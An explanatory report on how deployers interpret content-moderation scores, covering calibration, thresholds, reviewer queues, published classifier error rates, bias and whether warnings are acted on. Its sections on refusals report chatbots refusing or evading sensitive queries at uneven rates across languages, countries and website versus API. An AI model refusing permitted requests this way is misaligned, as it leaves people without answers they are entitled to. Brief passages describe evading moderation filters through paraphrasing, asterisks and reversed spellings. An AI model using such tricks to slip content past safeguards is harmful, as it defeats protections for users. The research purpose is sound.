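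A deployer can find out what a score means on its own service by labelling a sample of its messages. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues did this in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), using tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They took 50 tweets from each of 20 bands of Perspective scores, 1,000 in all, and had five people judge whether each was toxic. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2 that a tweet was toxic. They then fitted a curve that converts scores into probabilities. On tweets they had held back, the curve reduced the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, from 0.25 to 0.06.

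That is a large improvement for 1,000 labels, but the labels are less reliable than they appear from the curve. One of the five people considered 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, while another considered 103 toxic. Vidgen and colleagues used the majority judgement for each tweet. If a deployer has only one employee do the labelling, the classifier will be calibrated to that employee's judgement.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a simpler method that skips the formula, tries many thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a deployer with a single threshold doesn't need the score to be accurate except near that threshold, because for all other messages it only needs to know which side they fall on. But if the costs or the base rate change, the deployer has to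 find the threshold again, whereas with a score calibrated across its whole range it could just move the threshold.

Finding b is hard when harm is rare. If a service has a 0.1% base rate, a random sample of 1,000 messages will contain one harmful message on average, and often none. Tonneau and colleagues had people label 540,000 tweets. A small education company can't label that many messages, so it will have to use an estimate from a similar service, if it can find one.

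### What low, medium and high leave out

Many deployers never work with a score directly, because they choose a filter level and the provider's software applies it. In a sample response in Google Cloud's documentation, the sexual-content filter returns a probability score of 0.23 with the label "negligible". If that were a true probability, nearly one in four replies with that score would be harmful, and the children's company would want to block them all. But even the strictest setting that uses probability alone blocks only replies labeled "low" or higher, so it would allow them.

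Rounding causes a similar problem at the other end. Google Cloud describes its scores as rounded to one decimal place, though its sample responses show many more digits. The homework company's converted thresholds of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.998 would all round to 1.0, so the company could no longer tell whether a message warrants a helpline number or a phone call.

Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate the loss with 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Sorting the forecasts into ten bands shows that rain fell on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecaster put the chance at 40–49%. Most of that detail disappears with only two bands. A farmer who needs to cover the hay at a 20% chance of rain can't tell from "below 50%" whether to cover it.

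Microsoft's "low" and "high" settings have confused its customers too. In September 2025, one wrote in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that four hours with support had not settled whether "high" let more through or less. A numerical threshold is less likely to cause this kind of confusion.

### Probability and severity

If M varies from message to message, the deployer needs to know M for each message as well as a precise probability. Elkan's example is credit card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. The bank may therefore be right to refuse a very large payment that is probably legitimate and to approve a small one that looks more suspicious.

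Messages work the same way. Suppose a wrong block does 2 units of harm, a missed insult does 1 and a missed threat to a classmate does 200. The threshold for the insult is 2/3, so the app should let through a message that has a 60% chance of being one. The threshold for the threat is 2/202, or about 1%, so a 5% chance is enough to act on. If a provider combined probability and severity into a single number, it would be deciding for every deployer how much worse a threat is than an insult. The deployer would also find it harder to tell when a person should check a message, which is useful for an unlikely threat but hardly necessary for a near-certain insult.

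Google Cloud calculates probability and severity separately, but its filter blocks text when either score is too high rather than weighing them together as the cost rule requires. In one of its sample responses, a text has a negligible probability of being hate speech but a severity rating of "low", which is above "negligible". The strictest setting would block the text because of that severity rating, even though it is almost certainly not hate speech.

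Microsoft's Content Safety service rates text only for severity. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a scale from 0 to 7 that reflects the consequences of showing the content to people. Customers can ask for a shorter scale that merges neighbouring levels. For self-harm, the example at level 2 is "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair." The example at level 3 is a person who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Both become a 2 on the shorter scale, so a school couldn't use that score to tell classics homework from a request for help.

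A joke about other people's suicides ranks higher, at level 4. That order makes sense for a forum deciding what its readers should see, but a school that wants to know which pupil needs help would need nearly the reverse.

Raising or lowering a probability threshold may not give a deployer the effect of a severity scale. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,000 prompts and replies that people had sorted into five levels of severity. Under a strict policy, everything above "benign" counted as harmful, and under a loose one, only the top two levels did. Even with a new threshold chosen for each policy, the F1 score of one leading model, Qwen3Guard, was 19.2% lower on prompts under the loose policy than under the strict one. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harm caught. The paper's own model gives a severity score from 0 to 100, with suggested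 cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60.

Some of that fall in F1 is probably unrelated to severity. Half the test items were harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to drop when harmful items are rarer. The finding is still plausible, because training a model to tell safe from unsafe doesn't specifically teach it to give severe harms higher scores than mild ones.

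### When there aren't enough people to read the flags

Sending a doubtful message to a human reviewer is often better than blocking it or letting it through. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-based methods for forcing a decision on every case, however uncertain. To add a reviewer to the cost rule, let R be the cost of a review, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. Review then costs less than letting a message through when pM is more than R, and less than blocking it when (1 − p)F is more than R. With F at 10, M at 40 and R at 2, the app should let through anything below 5%, block anything above 80% and send the rest to the reviewer. Without a reviewer, it would block everything above 20%.

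This works as long as there are enough reviewers. If the million messages in the earlier example arrived in one week and each flag took a minute to read, reading all 20,880 flags would take 348 hours, a week's work for about nine full-time reviewers. They would find 900 harmful messages. A company with one reviewer has to leave most of the flags unread, and its real threshold is the score at which that person stops reading.

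When no threshold is reliable enough for automatic action, a deployer can still use the scores to put the worst messages first in a review queue. The scores then only have to be in the right order. Tonneau and colleagues found that no threshold made automatic removal of hate speech reliable, but that about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If a queue mixes several kinds of harm, the scores must also be comparable across them, so a 0.7 for spam has to be comparable to a 0.7 for self-harm.

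Each additional reviewer finds less hate than the last. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that on Nigerian Twitter, reviewing the 1% of tweets that a classifier ranked as most likely to be hateful would catch 60% of the hate. That is about 9,200 tweets a day, which a small team could manage. Catching 76% would require reviewing 10% of tweets, or about 92,000 a day. In most of the languages and countries that *HateDay* (2024) covered, reviewing 1% of tweets caught only 20–40% of the hate.

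Large platforms also consider how many people will see a post. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how Meta orders its review queues by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review will take. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a similar ranking for Twitter, based on how hateful each tweet was predicted to be and how much engagement it drew in its first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter reported having, the simulated reviews prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The simulation used engagement as a proxy for views. It also deliberately assumed slower review than platforms probably use, so the true cost may be lower.

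Predicted views don't help the homework company, because the pupil's message has no audience. Time matters for her because she writes at ten in the evening, and her teacher may not read an email until morning. The company could therefore have the app show the helpline number immediately and reserve the phone call for cases that someone on duty can check.

### What the deployer needs from the provider

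A deployer can't do any of these calculations with only a number between 0 and 1. It has to know whether the score represents probability, severity or neither, and what mix of harmful and harmless content the provider calibrated it on. It also needs the share of harmful content caught and the share of harmless content flagged at several thresholds, preferably measured on content like its own. If the provider returns labels, the deployer needs the cut-offs between them.

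OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one performance figure for each category, such as 0.826 for statements of self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well the model separates harmful from harmless content across all thresholds. It is useful for comparing two models on the same test, but it varies with the share of harmful items in the test, which the document doesn't state. The homework company also can't use it to work out how many alerts a threshold of 0.5 would produce. The document contains no false positive rates and nothing about calibration, but it links to a public test set that a determined deployer could use to measure some of this.

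Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, left commercial moderation services out of their tests because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. They want developers to publish calibration results with each guard model they release.

A deployer also needs to know when the scoring model changes. Google Cloud says it doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released, so a threshold that works should keep working until the deployer switches models. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Perspective's users often got no warning. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version of Perspective and found that about 10,000 prompts previously classified as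 toxic were now classified as non-toxic. A newspaper with a fixed threshold of 0.8 could have started publishing comments it used to hold back, without changing any settings. A deployer can guard against this by keeping a few hundred labelled messages and rescoring them every month.

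## How reliable are the signals that deployers receive?

Providers publish few error rates for their classifiers. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who send the classifiers labeled text and count the mistakes. The results depend heavily on the kind of text. In one test, Amazon's service classified 92% of reader comments correctly but missed half the hate speech in a collection of mostly slur-free text.

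### Five services, four kinds of text

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran that test for *Lost in Moderation* (2025), sending more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of English text. Civil Comments contains long reader comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. The other two, SBIC and ToxiGen, concentrate on *implicit* hate speech, which demeans a group through stereotypes, jokes or insinuation. People wrote the posts in SBIC, while a language model wrote much of ToxiGen.

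In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
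| OpenAI moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

OpenAI's 33% figure for ToxiGen is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. The paper reports that OpenAI classified 70.3% of the ToxiGen texts correctly. If half of the texts were hateful, as the paper says, OpenAI must have missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

No service did well on everything. All five flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Google's service flagged so much that it was often of little use as a filter. It flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

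A provider's own figures can mislead deployers whose text differs from the provider's. Jigsaw reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for its Perspective classifier. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hartmann and colleagues also measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but only 0.83 on ToxiGen, 0.74 on SBIC and 0.70 on HateXplain.

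Perspective scored three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen too low to flag them, but it usually ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.83. A lower threshold would have caught many of the sentences it missed.

Hartmann and colleagues therefore want providers to recommend thresholds for particular uses and to warn customers about known weaknesses, such as training on open hate speech but not on implicit hate. They found that Perspective explained how to interpret a score of 0.7 as opposed to 0.9, while most of the other services left customers to work it out. Google's documentation warned customers not to depend on its scores "for reliability or accuracy", although scores are the product's only output. Hartmann and colleagues also oppose automatic removal without safeguards, though they note that human moderators may defer to a score even when it is wrong.

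### Words that raise the score

Many of the mistakes come from single words. Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that mentioned a minority, swapped in the corresponding majority group and compared the scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term, which is enough to raise a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above an app's alert threshold of 0.5. For the broader label "LGBTQ+", the difference was only 0.05. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the term for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

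They then estimated how much each word contributed to the misclassifications. "Gay" and "muslim" were among the words that led OpenAI's service to flag harmless sentences in ToxiGen, while "lucky" and "health" helped hateful ones pass.

Two of the researchers also sorted about 2,000 mistakes by hand. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's. *Counter-speech*, in which somebody argues against hate speech and often repeats some of it, accounted for 6–9% of each service's false positives. A pupil who quotes an insult to object to it may therefore trigger the same alert as the pupil who used it. Implicit hate made up 19–28% of the misses.

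*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which service was biased. It compared OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai, and found OpenAI the least fair, particularly on comments about sexual orientation, and Google the fairest. One of its two measures was demographic parity, which compares how often a service flags comments about different groups. A service does very well on this measure if it flags comments at random, or if it flags nearly all of them, as Google's often did. A good classifier can do badly if the comments about one group are more abusive. The word swaps are better evidence of bias because only the group changes. A deployer whose provider describes a classifier as fair should ask how the provider measured fairness.

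### Seven scores for one sentence

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested how much the choice of provider matters, using more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, and most also had a phrase inciting people to act. They ran the sentences through OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four general language models prompted to rate hate speech.

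The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective to 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service. The size of the gap depended on which group the sentences attacked:

| Target of the hateful sentences | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.417 (OpenAI moderation) | 0.943 (Mistral moderation) |
| "Christians" | 0.588 (Perspective and GPT-4o) | 0.970 (Mistral moderation) |
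| Asian people | 0.627 (Perspective) | 0.999 (Mistral moderation) |
| Black people, using the most severe slur | 0.810 (Perspective) | 1.0 (Mistral moderation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Scores were most consistent for sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender. They varied most for groups defined by education, class or a shared interest, such as animal rights activists.

Each service scores on its own scale, so different scores can still lead to the same verdict. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral flags text at a score of 0.629 and OpenAI at about 0.40. They did not find either threshold in the documentation. For sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's average score was barely above its threshold and its scores varied widely, while Mistral's average was far above its threshold. The two services therefore probably gave opposite verdicts on many of these sentences.

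Some of these disagreements are about policy. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but many forum operators would want to remove praise for the Klan. Sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" produced a similar split. For racial slurs, especially those for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences at 0.855 or more and OpenAI's service at 0.142 or less. Neither is simply wrong, since Claude treats the slur itself as the harm and OpenAI's service scores the whole sentence. A deployer that doesn't test such cases won't know which definition of harm its service uses.

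According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the results with human judgements. That should help separate mistakes from policy differences.

### A filter whose settings made little difference

The streaming platform Twitch gives streamers a tool called AutoMod, which holds suspect chat messages until the streamer or a moderator approves them. Twitch supplies the detection and the streamer chooses among five levels of strictness, so the streamer's position is much like a deployer's.

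Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested Twitch's AutoMod by having bots post over 107,000 comments from four collections in channels that only the researchers could see. With every discrimination filter at its maximum, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. It caught 41% in a collection that people had written to fool classifiers, 19% in a collection of social media posts that every annotator had called offensive, and 6–7% in two collections of implicit hate. It also blocked about 16% of the harmless messages.

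The streamer's choice of moderation level had little effect. On one of the implicit collections, AutoMod caught 5.3% of hateful messages at the lowest active level and 6.4% at the highest.

AutoMod seems to miss hateful posts because it relies on slurs. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the ordinary name of each group with a slur in 110 hateful posts that AutoMod had missed, it caught all 110. They also asked GPT-4o to write supportive or educational sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, including one that began "All LGBTQ people should live freely". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the middle level and 98.5% at the highest, although Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear. These percentages would be lower for ordinary supportive messages, since the researchers chose phrases that were likely to be blocked.

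Better detection was available at the time. When Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's rules to seven general language models, the models caught between 72% and 86% of hateful messages in a balanced sample, compared with 24% for AutoMod. Twitch has to check live chat quickly, which may rule out the larger models, but one of the seven, with two billion parameters, is small enough to run on a laptop.

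### Rewording, language and the way in

A signal can also change when the harm stays the same. Achara and Chhabra had GPT-3.5 paraphrase political comments from Reddit. OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of the comments it had flagged before paraphrasing. When the researchers checked 100 harmful comments after paraphrasing, 16 had become harmless, so a softer meaning explains only a small part of the drop. Translating a sentence into German and back made much less difference.

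Cruder tricks were enough to evade Twitch's AutoMod. It caught all 50 sensitive phrases in their normal spelling, but only 4% when asterisks replaced some letters and none when the letters were reversed. It did better with altered spellings of a few notorious slurs.

*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models sometimes reverse a verdict on hate speech when the text contains markers of the speaker's ethnicity. The rate of reversals differed between ethnicities, and larger models were more consistent.

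Some deployers use no classifier and rely on the model to refuse bad requests, but refusals are uneven as well. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive queries, in 13 languages and from 12 countries. Evasive or partial answers made up 14.3% of replies in German and 24.9% in Zulu. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded the same German political statements about 74% more often when they were sent from India than from Brazil. The researchers suggest that gaps in the training data or deliberate choices could explain the differences between languages, but they couldn't tell which.

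*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, compared chatbot websites with APIs, the connections that deployers use. In October 2025, the team sent 100 sensitive prompts to Gemini and ChatGPT through both. Based on GPT-4o's judgements, each website refused or softened 18% of its answers, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. A separate classifier put the figures at 82% for the websites and 58% for the APIs. Both methods found the websites stricter, but their estimates are too far apart to establish the size of the gap. If the homework company tests awkward questions on the ChatGPT website before launch, it may be testing a more cautious system than its pupils will get.

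### What newer tests change

The 2024 error rates are too outdated to guide a choice of service today. OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024, but Hartmann and colleagues tested an earlier one, as did Achara and Chhabra. Microsoft now promotes its Content Safety service and Amazon promotes Bedrock Guardrails, but the table covers different products from these companies. Perspective is about to close. Fasching and Lelkes tested OpenAI's newer model, but the general models in their study are about two years old.

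The 2026 tests cover other systems, so they can't update the table line by line, but they show which weaknesses persist. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of downloadable models and a few of OpenAI's on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones, including the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". OpenAI's much newer gpt-5.4-mini also flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones.

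Models built specifically for moderation raised fewer false alarms on average than the general models did, but some missed many harmful items, including Llama Guard 3 (34.5%) and ShieldGemma (50.2%). ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so part of its miss rate comes from harms it was not designed to detect. A deployer using it as a general safety filter would still miss those harms.

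Hu also found that trivial details of the set-up could matter. Each model answered A to flag an item or B to leave it alone. Hu swapped the letters in 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and in four of them the model went from tending to over-flag to tending to under-flag, or the reverse.

The results are much better for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service for platforms with young users. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested it in October on 2,332 invented cases of bullying, romance scams and four other harms. In English, it flagged 88.6% of harmful cases and 1.3% of harmless ones, even though most of the harmless cases closely resembled harmful ones. It caught at least as many harmful cases in Ukrainian and in mixtures of Ukrainian with Russian or English, an exception to the older finding that moderation tools work worse outside English.

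There are reasons to discount the headline figure. A company working for Tuteliq commissioned the study, although Tuzhykov designed the test and Tuteliq had no editorial control. Two language models wrote nearly all the cases. Tuteliq caught only 19 of 28 harmful cases (68%) in a small set written by a third model, which suggests it might do worse on messages from real people.

Tuteliq also caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from bystanders. If a pupil told the homework app that classmates were tormenting someone, Tuteliq would have a more than one in three chance of missing the report. Tuteliq offers special settings for reports of harm, which Tuzhykov didn't test, but deployers would have to know they needed them.

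### Test sentences and live traffic

Even a recent and careful test is limited evidence of how reliable flags will be in a live service. Harmful items usually make up about half of a test set, while in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators judged only 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts unsafe. As the earlier base-rate calculations showed, this difference greatly affects what share of flags are correct.

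The labels in a test set can also be wrong, so a classifier's apparent errors are sometimes disagreements with whoever labelled the data. When Hartmann and colleagues reread their sample of mistakes, they considered 10% of OpenAI's false positives hateful and 12% of its false negatives harmless.

Most tests use single messages, but our pupil's message about not seeing the point of being here might come after half an hour of work on *Romeo and Juliet*. A person who read the whole conversation would probably understand the message, but a classifier that received only that message would not. AutoMod seems to judge each message separately. Shukla and colleagues posted 100 hateful messages on their own and then with 100 harmless ones mixed in, and AutoMod stopped the same 35 both times. A service that reads whole conversations may still catch less of the harm in them. Tuteliq caught 92.7% of harmful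 single messages and 87.7% of harmful conversations.

Tests built from templates such as "All [group] are [insult]" also leave out much of what people actually write. People use local slang and in-jokes, and if a filter blocks them, they try another spelling. This suggests that filters will often perform worse in live use than in tests, though a filter in a school app where hardly anyone tries to evade it might do better.

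Real posts avoid some of these problems. In the Bluesky study, annotators agreed that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were unsafe, but considered the rest acceptable. They also found unsafe posts that Bluesky's software and human moderators had missed.

A deployer can learn something from records it already has. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains how a platform can use reversed decisions and confirmed user reports to check its claims about accuracy. Suppose a classifier catches 900 harmful messages in a month, and moderators confirm user reports of another 300 that it missed. The classifier caught at most 75% of the harmful messages (900 of 1,200), and less if others went unreported. The paper is purely theoretical, and the method needs people who see the messages and report them. Nobody else sees what our pupil types to a homework app,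 so the company would have no reports to count.

### Errors that arrive with the score

A deployer can correct some of its provider's mistakes. In Tuzhykov's English test, every harmful gambling case had a higher risk score than every harmless one, yet Tuteliq's recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful cases. A deployer that set its own risk score threshold could have caught every harmful case without a false alarm.

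Changing the threshold can't fix the problem when a classifier scores harmless text higher than harmful text. Suppose it gives 0.3 to a sly remark about gay people and 0.5 to a pupil's account of coming out. The homework company can catch the first only by also flagging the second. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't change their order. Hu's correction made the confidence scores of general models much more accurate but changed none of their verdicts. Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining several models, which should even out differences in how they treat particular groups. This may help less with implicit hate, because a second service could easily miss the same sentences as the first.

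The company also has to know that something needs correcting. A wrongly blocked pupil may complain, but a missed message produces no alert and looks like any other message in the logs. Even blocking can be hard to see. In the Twitch tests, some messages appeared neither in the chat nor in the queue where streamers review what AutoMod has held. Shukla and colleagues concluded that Twitch had removed them at an earlier stage. This happened to 55% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender, so a streamer could easily credit AutoMod with blocks it hadn't made.

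Signals can also change without any action by the deployer. Tuzhykov sent every case to the same version of Tuteliq three times, and 3.2% received a different verdict at least once. The next day's release caught 94.3% of harmful cases, up from 90.5%, but false positives also rose from 1.6% to 2.4%. Most customers would welcome that trade, but they didn't choose it, and new releases came out almost daily. Tuzhykov advises deployers to record the version with every decision. Without that record, the company couldn't easily tell whether a sudden rise in alerts came from the pupils or from the software.

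The homework company can find some of these errors by writing its own test messages and sending them through the whole app. The set should include a message from a pupil who says she is gay, one from a pupil who quotes an insult to complain about it, and one from a pupil who reports that a friend is in danger. Fifty such messages would be too few to measure the error rate reliably, but they could reveal that the app ignores nearly every report about a friend.

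## Do the recipients of warnings act on them?

Suppose the provider scores our pupil's message correctly and the homework company does nothing. The company may have nobody on duty at ten in the evening, or nobody who knows how to write the rule. It may have capable staff but little reason to assign them the job, since a missed message rarely brings a complaint. Or someone may have read the message, recognised Juliet and decided to leave the pupil alone.

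A deployer may not act on a flag because it lacks the staff, has no motive to, or has considered the flag and disagrees. These cases can look identical in a log, but the remedy depends on the cause. Adding staff only helps a company that cares about the warnings, and pressure won't do much if nobody is there to handle them. Considered disagreement may need no remedy, because decisions are left to deployers mainly so that they can add their own judgement to the provider's, which they wouldn't do if they acted on every flag.

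### Custom chatbots and a rule nobody checks

Figures on how many deployers use moderation scores, or change the default settings, are hard to find. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) examined 149 Android apps that use language models and recorded whose models they used. OpenAI's models were in 111 of the apps, so most of the developers could have had moderation scores for free, but this doesn't show how many requested them. The apps' code is public on GitHub, so a researcher could search it for requests to the moderation service and see what each app does with the results.

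Researchers have, however, counted breaches of a simpler rule. Custom GPTs are chatbots that people build inside ChatGPT, and some send data to outside services. According to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), OpenAI requires these GPTs to link to a privacy policy but doesn't review what the policy says. The study found working links for 92 of 109 outside domains. Five of the other links led only to a service's home page, and one GPT still had a placeholder address.

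*Do No Harm?* (2026) found worse results among medical GPTs. Of 170 that could use outside services, only 73 (43%) had a privacy policy that people could open. Seven linked to an unrelated policy. The earlier study counted domains rather than GPTs, so the difference doesn't show that matters got worse between 2025 and 2026.

Hardly anyone objects on principle to providing a working link, and fixing one takes minutes, so the most likely reason builders left links broken is that they faced no consequences. This is some evidence that deployers neglect duties a provider sets but doesn't check. It is weak evidence about how deployers treat moderation scores, because a message about suicide is much more alarming than a dead link, and because custom GPTs run inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI does the enforcement itself.

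### A company that buys its scores

Bluesky comes closer to the homework company's position, because it buys scores from another firm and writes its own rules for using them. It sends images to Hive, which sells moderation classifiers, and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of about a hundred visual categories. Bluesky's software turns some of these scores into labels. For instance, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. The software ignores many other categories, however high they score.

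Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, investigated what these rules miss. They took 336 single-image posts that Bluesky had labelled automatically and matched each with the most similar unlabelled post in a sample of 40 million. They then ran both sets through Hive and a copy of Bluesky's published rules. The copy flagged 311 of the 336 labelled posts, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the real system, though the rules date from April 2024 and Bluesky may have changed them since.

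The copy flagged only 47 of the 336 similar posts. Two annotators looked at the other 289 and judged 36 of them harmful. Hive had scored 22 of those 36 at 0.55 or higher in a relevant category, but below Bluesky's threshold. Those that narrowly missed the self-harm threshold typically scored about 0.75. The other 14 had scored 0.8 or higher in a category that Bluesky's rules don't use. Hive's classifier had therefore detected something in all 36 posts, but the rules discarded it.

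Lack of capacity doesn't explain these gaps very well, since software reads the scores and another rule would cost little to run. Some gaps may reflect disagreement about what to label. A lower self-harm threshold would catch more harmful images but would probably also label more body art that only resembles injuries. The ignored categories include cleavage and shirtless men, and a company might reasonably not want to label every beach photograph. Other gaps may be oversights that nobody had reason to revisit. Nobody can tell which gaps are deliberate unless Bluesky explains its choices.

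A middle course would be to send images that score between 0.55 and the threshold to a person, but Bluesky's human moderators already have more than they can read. Singh and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 random posts harmful. Ten were in categories that software mostly handles, and Bluesky had labelled six of them. The other 17 were in categories that depend on people, such as rudeness and threats, and Bluesky had labelled none of them. The true rates could be quite different because these numbers are small, but the gap fairly clearly exists because moderators mostly see posts that users report or that something else brings to their attention.

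Labelling speed follows the same pattern. Across 10.7 million labelled posts from 2025, the median time between a post and its label was 5.5 seconds for pornography and 10.2 seconds for self-harm. It was 8.4 days for rudeness, 10.8 days for threats and 13 days for intolerance. After 10.8 days, most of the people who were going to see a threat have presumably already seen it. Singh and colleagues inferred from the delays which labels involve people, and their conclusions are largely consistent with Bluesky's transparency report.

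Once Bluesky has applied a label, the app acts on it automatically. It hides threats and puts a warning over self-harm content unless the user has changed the settings. Labels from independent labelers have less effect because they affect only the people who subscribe to them.

*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found that newer labelers issued 1,082,207 labels in April 2024, 88.7% of the total, although Bluesky's official labeler had been the only one for its first 11 months. But a labeler with no subscribers doesn't change what anyone sees, however many labels it issues. Singh and colleagues left independent labelers for later research, noting that the need to subscribe can limit their reach. Users may not subscribe because they haven't heard of a labeler, don't care or dislike its judgements, and the number of labels doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

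### One list, two browsers

Web browsers provide much better figures on how end users respond to warnings, because two browsers used the same list of dangerous websites. Google's Safe Browsing service lists sites that spread malicious software (malware) or imitate other sites to steal passwords (phishing). In 2013, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox both checked pages against this list and covered dangerous ones with a full-screen warning. Users could go back or click past the warning.

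In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. The table gives the share that users clicked past. Its last row covers certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity and don't depend on Google's list.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
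| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded the malware and phishing warnings. False alarms on Google's list were so rare that people who clicked past a warning were nearly always taking a real risk. The data came only from people who had agreed to share it, and Akhawe and Felt thought these people might be more willing than average to ignore a warning.

The browsers' results differed partly because the browsers warned about different things. If a well-known newspaper's website accidentally loaded an advertisement from a listed domain, Chrome covered the whole page with a warning, which readers who trusted the newspaper might not believe. Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page with no warning. This probably helps explain why Chrome's malware figure varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week while Firefox's hardly changed.

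It explains less of the gap for phishing, where such cases were rarer. Firefox's warning may have been more frightening, or its users more cautious. Some users may also have trusted their own judgement too much. Linux users clicked past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing.

Certificate warnings were different because many came from harmless but badly configured sites, so ignoring one could be sensible. Chrome's users reacted differently to different problems, clicking past 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. This suggests they weren't ignoring warnings indiscriminately, though it doesn't prove they understood the risk. Repeated warnings may also have worn them down, since Chrome showed the warning every time, even for a site they had already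 accepted, while Firefox could save their choice.

This memory also affects the figures. Someone who turned back from one site but visited another nine times despite its invalid certificate would have clicked past 90% of Chrome's warnings but only 50% of Firefox's, because Firefox would have warned them about the second site only once. A deployer that counts how often staff dismiss alerts could similarly count one decision nine times if a pupil's essay on *Hamlet* sets off nine alerts.

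The homework company's alert problem will probably be closer to the certificate row than the malware row. At the base rates discussed earlier, most of its alerts about suicidal thoughts would be false, and a teacher who has opened 20 alerts that turned out to be about homework may well skip the next one. Skipping it would be less careless than clicking past a malware warning, but a pupil in trouble would still get no response.

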